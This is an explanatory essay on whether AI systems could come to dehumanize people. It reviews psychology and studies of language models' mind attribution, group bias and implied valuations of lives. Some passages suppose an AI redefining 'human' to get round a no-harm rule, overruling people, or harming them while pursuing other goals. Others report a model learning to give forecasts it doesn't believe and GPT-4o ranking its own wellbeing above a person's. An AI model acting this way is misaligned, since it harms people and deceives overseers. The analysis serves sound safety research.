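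Finally, David Livingstone Smith thinks that dehumanization helps killers disable an automatic inhibition against killing people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he suggests that Heinrich Himmler devised the gas chambers partly because they spared guards the face-to-face encounters that might trigger this inhibition. An AI without the inhibition would have nothing to disable, but developers try to create something similar by training AI systems not to harm people. A system whose rule protects "humans" could get around it by deciding that certain people don't qualify, much as the paediatrician Wilhelm Bayer argued that the disabled children in the Nazi killing programme did not. Of all the proposed reasons for dehumanization, this one seems the most likely to apply to AI, because it requires no emotion, only a rule, a goal that conflicts with it, and a definition of "human" vague enough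 to exclude some people.

### Slow beside a faster mind

An AI might also come to rank people low just by comparing their abilities with its own. If people seemed slow and irrational to it, its view of them would resemble animalistic dehumanization.

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a mind that runs a million times faster than ours. In one week, it would have the equivalent of about 19,000 years to think. A human conversation might seem as slow to it as the growth of a hedge seems to us.

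Speed seems to affect how people judge minds. In four studies reported in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (2007), Morewedge, Preston and Wegner found that participants attributed more thought, intention and consciousness to people, animals, robots and animations that moved at about natural human speed than to those that moved faster or slower. If an AI had the same bias but took its own speed as normal, it would see people as having very little mind.

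However, the bias may have less to do with minds than with general impressions. In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler showed participants videos of people walking and found that those who walked at an average speed made a better overall impression than slow or fast walkers. Participants may therefore credit slow walkers with less mind because they think less of them in general, which would be another case of the desirability confound.

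Another, simpler reason to doubt that an AI would notice our slowness is that current language models do no computing while they wait for a reply. If a user takes a week to answer, the model receives the answer just as it would have after a second, unless something in the text reveals the date. This reason would not apply to a system that ran continuously and watched people through cameras.

Even an AI that found people slow and muddled would not necessarily feel contempt for them. We think babies are bad at planning, but we take special care not to hurt them. A more likely danger is what the psychologist Susan Fiske calls "pitying dehumanization". The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a common attitude to elderly and disabled people, whom others see as warm but incompetent. An AI with this attitude might look after people very well but never let them decide anything important.

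Yudkowsky also compares the possible gap in intelligence between an artificial mind and people to the gap between people and wolves. A wolf can't understand how a gun works or what it takes to make one. But he warns that the comparison is poorly suited to detailed stories, and this warning should also cover stories about how the superior mind would regard us. People have seen wolves as vermin, as noble animals and as the ancestors of their pets.

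### Predictable to a mind that models people well

People could also look like machines to an AI if it could predict them well enough. Predictability seems to affect how people perceive minds. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) gives the example of a car, which seems mindless while it responds predictably to the driver but may seem to have a mind of its own when it starts to stall and lurch.

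The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a much more extreme case, which Daniel Dennett discusses in a passage on Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. Martians far more intelligent than us arrive on Earth, and we are to them as simple thermostats are to clever engineers. They can predict everything we do from physics alone, so they don't need to suppose that anyone believes or wants anything. When they look at Wall Street, they see particles moving about rather than brokers and bids.

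Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do.

- The **physical stance** uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. A cook uses it to predict what happens to a pot left on the burner.
- The **design stance** assumes that the thing will work as designed. We use it to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
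- The **intentional stance** treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expect it to act accordingly.

On Dennett's account, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires really does have beliefs. He replies to Nozick that Martians who saw only particles would therefore be missing something. A broker can order the same shares by phone in countless physically different ways, all with the same effect on the market. The Martians would not see what these cases have in common, however good their predictions were.

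Dennett's argument gives some reason to doubt that an AI would see people as mechanisms. Predicting a person particle by particle is far beyond any existing computer, but reasoning from people's beliefs and desires predicts them well and takes little computation. A language model also learns about people from writing that describes them in these terms. As it gets better at predicting people, it may rely more on what they believe and want.

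But this is only partly reassuring. In Dennett's sense, even a thermostat has beliefs, and nobody worries about harming one. An AI could attribute beliefs to people because doing so is useful, and still doubt that they feel anything or that their feelings matter. Being able to predict people is not evidence that they feel nothing. Parents can often predict exactly when a tired child will cry, because they know what upsets the child.

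### Accurate judgment, bias and moral weight

An AI that concluded that people think slowly might be right. It could still misjudge what people are like, or judge them correctly and give their interests too little weight. An AI planning to replace a block of flats with a data centre, for example, could make either mistake about the residents.

| | It gives people's interests full weight | It gives people's interests less weight |
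|---|---|---|
| **Its judgment of people is accurate** | It knows the residents will need weeks to understand the plan, so it gives them weeks. | It knows the same thing, and overrules the residents because it thinks slow reasoners matter less. |
| **Its judgment of people is biased** | It needs the site, so it underestimates how much the residents would mind moving. It compensates them fully for the distress it expects, which is too little. | It underestimates their distress, and thinks human distress hardly matters anyway. |

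The AI does nothing wrong by giving the residents more time, even though it thinks they are slower than it is. A low rating is worrying only if it is false or if the AI treats it as a reason to care less about them.

The AI that understands the residents and overrules them has made no mistake about their minds, so better information about people would not correct it. The philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes, thinks that many human dehumanizers likewise recognize that their victims can feel, but don't accept this as a reason not to mistreat them. On Peter Singer's view, this is wrong because how we should treat a being depends on its interests, such as its interest in not suffering, and not on its species. Thinking slowly doesn't make a burn hurt less, so it is no reason to give someone's pain less weight.

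Bias could also lead an AI to see less mind in people. *Lost in the crowd* cites research in which people credited animals with less mind when they intended to eat them, and Rai and colleagues found that people saw less mind in a stranger whom they imagined hurting for money. Feelings such as guilt may explain these results in people, but an AI could develop a similar bias without them. Suppose its developers reward it for productive plans that upset few people, and rely on its own forecasts of how upset people will be. Training would then favour low forecasts, whether or not they were accurate. The system might also learn to report low forecasts that it doesn't believe, which would be deception rather than bias.

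### Understanding people without feeling for them

Some researchers think the main danger is that AI understands emotions without having any. In Crable's article, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio says that an empathic AI must not only read people's inner states but also plan as if harm to others were happening to itself. The article compares current AI to sociopaths, who can learn what to say to a grieving person but don't share the grief. In a 2019 paper, Damasio and Kingson Man proposed machines that would treat certain internal variables as their own "health" and try to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance, and good ones would restore it.

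The legal scholar Elina Nerantzi compares some AI agents to Jack Abbott, a convicted killer who wrote that he knew certain emotions only through words and reading. The comparison fits language models well, since they learn mostly from words.

An AI without feelings would not necessarily treat people badly. Sociopaths are dangerous partly because they want money, sex and status and will hurt others to get them. A system without these desires would have fewer reasons to exploit anyone. Feeling also doesn't reliably prevent dehumanization. In the oxytocin experiment, the hormone widened the gap between ingroup and outgroup, even though it promotes empathy. Inzlicht and colleagues cite other research in which people broke norms of fairness to benefit someone they empathized with.

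Damasio's proposal might give AI a motive for dehumanization that it otherwise lacks. If people dehumanize others partly because they fear death, a machine that could suffer damage and cared about avoiding it might develop something similar. Nobody knows whether it would, but a machine that protects its own health won't necessarily protect ours. Its designers would have to make sure that harm to people also upset the machine's own balance.

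### Goals that leave people out

Yudkowsky's explanation of why AI might harm people doesn't depend on what the AI thinks of them. In his 2008 chapter, he argues that an AI could destroy us without hating us, because we are made of atoms it might use for something else. Sotala and Gloor (2017) summarize this scenario as one in which an AI kills humans as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Such an AI would be far more indifferent than a factory owner who overworks his staff, because the owner may at least need to persuade himself that they don't suffer. An AI that never cared about suffering would have no need to deny it, so it could give people the highest rating on every measure of humanness and still be just as dangerous to them.

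*But why would the AI kill us?* illustrates the point with horses. Many horses are still alive although the economy no longer needs them, because some people like having them around, whether or not they think horses are clever. If the comparison holds, people would be safe with a superior AI that cared about them, even if it thought they were simple.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even if an AI trained on human writing cared about people a little, that would probably not be enough. An AI that wanted to preserve people might first edit them to suit its other preferences, much as a human conservationist might remove agonizing parasites from nature. Or it might decide that all living things count almost equally, and build a paradise for nematodes because these tiny worms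 are the most numerous animals. Moral ranking would then again be part of the explanation, because people would suffer from being given no more weight than worms. The nematodes are one of several deliberately strange examples, not a prediction.

An AI's view of people would matter most if it cared about minds in general, or if its developers had trained it to protect "persons". A great deal would then depend on who it thought qualified and how much each of them counted. If its goals had nothing to do with minds, its opinion of ours would make little difference.

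Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI's good behaviour today is little evidence of what it will do once it is far more capable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nothing could prove such predictions wrong. An AI may well behave differently when it has more power, but the objection has some force, because anyone who gives no weight to an AI's good behaviour shouldn't give much weight to its bad behaviour either. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore supports uncertainty about future systems better than confidence that they will be indifferent to us.

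### What an AI might learn from us

Training also gives language models an advantage over most people who dehumanize others. A person usually knows little about the inner life of people in distant groups, while a model has processed diaries, letters and novels from many such groups, including detailed accounts of guilt, grief and nostalgia. If people deny strangers these feelings partly because they seldom witness them, there is less reason for a model to make the same mistake.

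The same material includes propaganda, racist jokes and centuries of writing that likens foreigners to animals. A model could reproduce these comparisons just because they are in its training data, even if it does not fear death, defend its rank or run faster than we do. Human authors write with contempt about a particular nation, race or class much more often than about humanity as a whole, so a model that learned dehumanization by imitation would probably direct it at some people rather than everyone.

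## What do tests of language models show about how they regard people?

Researchers have asked current language models about minds, studied how they write about groups, and had them choose between people. The results are hard to interpret because the same answer can have different causes. Suppose a model writes that foreigners are stupid. It may only be imitating human authors, and would write something else if the preceding text were different. It may have a stable disposition to treat foreigners badly, which should show up across many prompts and tasks. Or it may perceive foreigners as having less mind and treat them worse for that reason. Only the third case would closely resemble mind denial in people.

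### How much mind models attribute

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, questioned three small models from 2024: Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The models gave ratings from 0 to 10 on questions such as how far a cheetah experiences emotions or the average robot has consciousness. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the models answered each question 100 times with this training in force and 100 times with it disabled. The researchers also had answers from 500 Americans, collected in 2023, to all the questions except those about humans.

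| Rated | Rise in rating with safety training disabled | Compared with the 500 people, training in force | Compared with the 500 people, training disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.74 | no comparison | no comparison |
| Animals | 1.62 | lower | lower |
| Machines such as robots and cars | 2.13 | lower | higher |
| Chatbots | 2.28 | lower | higher |
| Mountains, wind, trees and other natural things | 2.32 | lower | higher |

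With their safety training in place, the models attributed less mind to everything nonhuman than people did. The training had the least effect on ratings of humans, where it was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.050). It may affect a model's view of humans more than these ratings reflect, since a model that already rates humans close to 10 has little room to rate them higher.

The 500 people did not rate humans, so we can't tell from the study whether models credit people with less mind than people credit one another. It also gives each kind of entity a single score rather than separate scores for agency and experience. The researchers didn't use lists of secondary emotions or the Ascent scale, so their results are hard to compare with most research on dehumanization.

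Kim and colleagues suggest that the models may have an "AI-centric bias", because they attribute too much mind to machines, which are relatively like them, and too little to animals. If so, they would be using themselves as the standard for other minds, as people do. This explanation fits poorly with the finding that, with the safety training in force, the models attributed less mind to machines than people did. It also doesn't explain why, when the training was disabled, their ratings of mountains and wind, which are nothing like language models, rose as much as their ratings of chatbots.

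A simpler explanation is that disabling the training made the models more likely to agree in general. Every question asked how far something has a mental quality, so this would raise all the scores. But when the researchers compared Llama-3-8B's internal activity before and after the developers' tuning, they found that affirming a robot's consciousness had come to resemble complying with a harmful request, while affirming that a robot is durable had not. The tuning therefore seems to have affected claims about minds in particular.

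Disabling the safety training did not significantly change how well the models worked out what characters in a story believe. The ability to reason about minds is therefore at least partly separate from the readiness to say that something has a mind. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested this ability with two games. In one, a player decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, did about as well as people at this game and better than people at a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned to different depths.

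The ability to work out what people believe is compatible with any view of them. A nurse and a con artist both need it. In Zhou and Hare's experiments, the children who understood other people's beliefs were the ones who rated the other team as less human.

### A preference for text written by models

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested five models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model read pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and recommended one from each pair. It saw every pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing which descriptions were written by a model. The table shows how often each chose the item with the model-written description.

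| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, smaller for papers, and absent for films when GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries. The human figures are rough because only six people judged each kind of item. The people could also say they had no preference, while the models were instructed to pick one.

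This experiment is closer to how models are used in practice than a questionnaire is, because people do ask AI assistants what to buy. Laurito and colleagues warn that such assistants could discriminate against people who can't or won't pay for a model's help with their writing. This would be harmful whatever the cause, but it wouldn't show that the models think less of people. The prompts didn't identify who wrote each text, so the models may have favored a certain style, as an editor might favor short sentences without doubting the humanity of people who write long ones.

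Search systems show a similar preference. According to *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), earlier researchers found that these systems favoured model-written passages over human ones with the same meaning, possibly because they treat predictable text as more relevant. A system that matches passages to queries can do this without having any opinion of who wrote them, and the same may be true of a language model.

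If models favoured their own kind, we might expect each to prefer its own text to any other. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this on Laurito and colleagues' data by estimating how often each model should choose its own text, given how strongly all five models preferred that text and how strongly that model preferred model-written text in general. The models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a margin of error from −0.8 to 4.6, so the difference could be chance. The data would probably have shown a preference of 3.4 points or more.

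In a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written. Żatuchin found a preference of about 15 points for the model-written passages. But a model's own passage repeated the answer the model would have given anyway, so the model may have favoured the passage because it matched that answer.

The five models could still favour model-written text in general because they recognize it as the work of other models. To test this, researchers could label each text as written by a person or a model, then swap the labels. If a model's choices followed the labels, style could not explain them. Such a test should also use newer models, since Żatuchin only reanalysed the original answers.

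### "We are" and "they are"

Experiments on group bias give clearer evidence of imitation. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models, including GPT-2 from 2019 and GPT-4 from 2023, write sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". Another program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers compared the odds of a positive sentence after "We are" with the odds after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence after "They are" with the odds after "We are".

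| Source of the sentences | Higher odds of a positive sentence after "We are" | Higher odds of a negative sentence after "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| Models given only the two opening words | 93% | 115% |
| Human-written web text | 68% | 70% |
| Models in real conversations | 80% | 57% |
| Users in the same conversations | 86% | 158% |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models, original versions | 86% | 83% |
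| The same models after training on partisan American tweets | 361% | 550% |

Most of the models given only the opening words showed about as much bias as the human text. The last two rows are better evidence that the bias comes from the training data, because the bias grew when the researchers changed the data. When they removed the positive sentences about "us" and the negative ones about "them" from the tweets, GPT-2 was about as biased as before the extra training, or less biased. Models tuned on people's preferences, as chatbots are, tended to show less bias than their original versions.

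But these sentences don't show how models regard humanity. The "we" in them is usually a group of people, such as a company or, in one GPT-2 sentence, "a group of talented young people". The desirability confound is even stronger here than in the trait studies, because the program measured only how negative a sentence was. For example, it classified an apology to customers as negative.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, directly tested the division between AI and people. They put 64 AI agents based on language models into two groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. Each agent picked one of 13 options, which ranged from favouring one recipient to favouring the other. When both groups consisted of agents, the agents gave more to their own group. When the agents were told that the other group was entirely human, this favouritism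 disappeared.

In this experiment, other agents received fewer points if they belonged to another group, but humans did not. Wang and colleagues think that the models learned group bias from human writing and also learned a norm that protects people. They report that the bias can return when agents aren't sure that the other party is human. Like a rule against harming "humans", such a norm can fail to protect people who aren't recognized as human.

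The agents may also have been repeating a well-known result. Dividing points between arbitrary groups is a classic psychology experiment, and many textbooks report that people usually favour their own group. A model could reproduce that result without tending to favour its group in other situations. Researchers could check by disguising the task, for instance as a decision about sharing computing time between two teams.

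### The implied value of a life

The most alarming results come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave models pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries, and made them choose one. From many such choices they estimated the utility of each outcome, a number that is higher the more strongly the model prefers it. For each group of people, they then fitted a curve:

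*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the number of lives, and *a* and *b* are constants for each group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is 1 for both Americans and Japanese people, while *b* is 0 for Americans and 2.3 for Japanese people. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, because ln 1 is 0. It takes about ten American lives to reach the same utility, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The logarithm turns modest differences in utility into large ratios. A gap of 0.7 implies about two lives for one, and a gap of 4.6 implies about a hundred.

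By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring people from one country over those from another when asked directly.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the forced choice was creating the ranking of countries. They had GPT-4o compare lives from the same 11 countries. The model again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that had one.

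This is strong evidence that the ranking depends on how researchers ask, but it doesn't show which answer is more revealing. Training may have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal. A system that has to send the only ambulance to one of two patients can't answer "No preference", so even a slight leaning could matter. But someone who has to choose between two identical coins may habitually pick one without valuing it more. Such a habit could explain consistent choices between equal numbers of lives, but would less easily explain choosing one life over several.

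The wording may also have contributed. Mazeika and colleagues described the options as observations and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. This could lead a model to guess what else would be true in each world instead of comparing only the lives.

Khan and colleagues retested only the comparison between countries. The finding that GPT-4o ranked itself above some people came from the same method, so their criticism gives reason to doubt it too. But their results don't show how the model would have answered questions about itself if it could have given a neutral answer.

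*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, applied a similar method to models from 2025. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, saving a White person from terminal illness was worth an eighth as much as saving a Black person, and in GPT-5's, White people were worth a twentieth as much as others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave results similar to GPT-5's, while Grok 4 Fast's answers valued the groups about equally. The objections to the original method apply here too, and the post is openly opinionated, so the exact ratios deserve little trust.

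Traditional racist writing usually ranks White people above others, so a model that merely copied it would produce the opposite order from the one in these ratios. Training against racial prejudice may have overcorrected. The rankings compare groups of people and don't measure how the models value humanity as a whole. They also don't show that the models deny anyone a mind, which is different from giving a life less weight.

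### From answers to conduct

Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that the preferences they measured are more than random answers. The largest models were very consistent, with fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples forming a loop (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 percent of the time.

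But a model that answers consistently in one format can answer differently in another. Khan and colleagues gave survey questions to five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. People's answers also depend on format, as the studies of the Ascent scale show.

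Removing forced choices does not fully solve the problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that researchers can hardly learn a model's priorities without making it trade one good thing for another, but that its answers to two-option questions may not carry over to other situations. Offering more than two options is a reasonable compromise, but the model is still only describing what it would choose.

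Developers use safety training to make models give acceptable answers, so a questionnaire may measure little more than how well that training worked. Surveys of people mostly don't have this problem. In Kim and colleagues' study, ratings of chatbots' minds moved by more than two points while the models' ability to reason about beliefs hardly changed. An answer that can change this much by itself is weak evidence of how the model would behave when doing a job.

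Showing that a model perceives people in a certain way is harder still. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the larger models' preferences from their internal activity, so the preferences have some basis inside the model. But activity that predicts which person a model will save doesn't show whether the model represents the other person as feeling less. The activity might instead reflect the person's nationality, or how often similar people appear in sympathetic stories.

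Asking a model the same question 100 times is also different from asking 100 people. Research on dehumanization often compares differences between people, and Kim and colleagues had only three models, too few for such a comparison. Researchers could instead vary the people the model judges. A model might first rate how much each of twenty fictional employees suffers from night work, and then, in a separate conversation without those ratings, assign their shifts. If it gave more night shifts to the employees it had rated as suffering less, even though their files described equal distress, the ratings would be connected to its conduct. Changing only the description of an employee's feelings would then show whether those feelings affect the model's answers at all.
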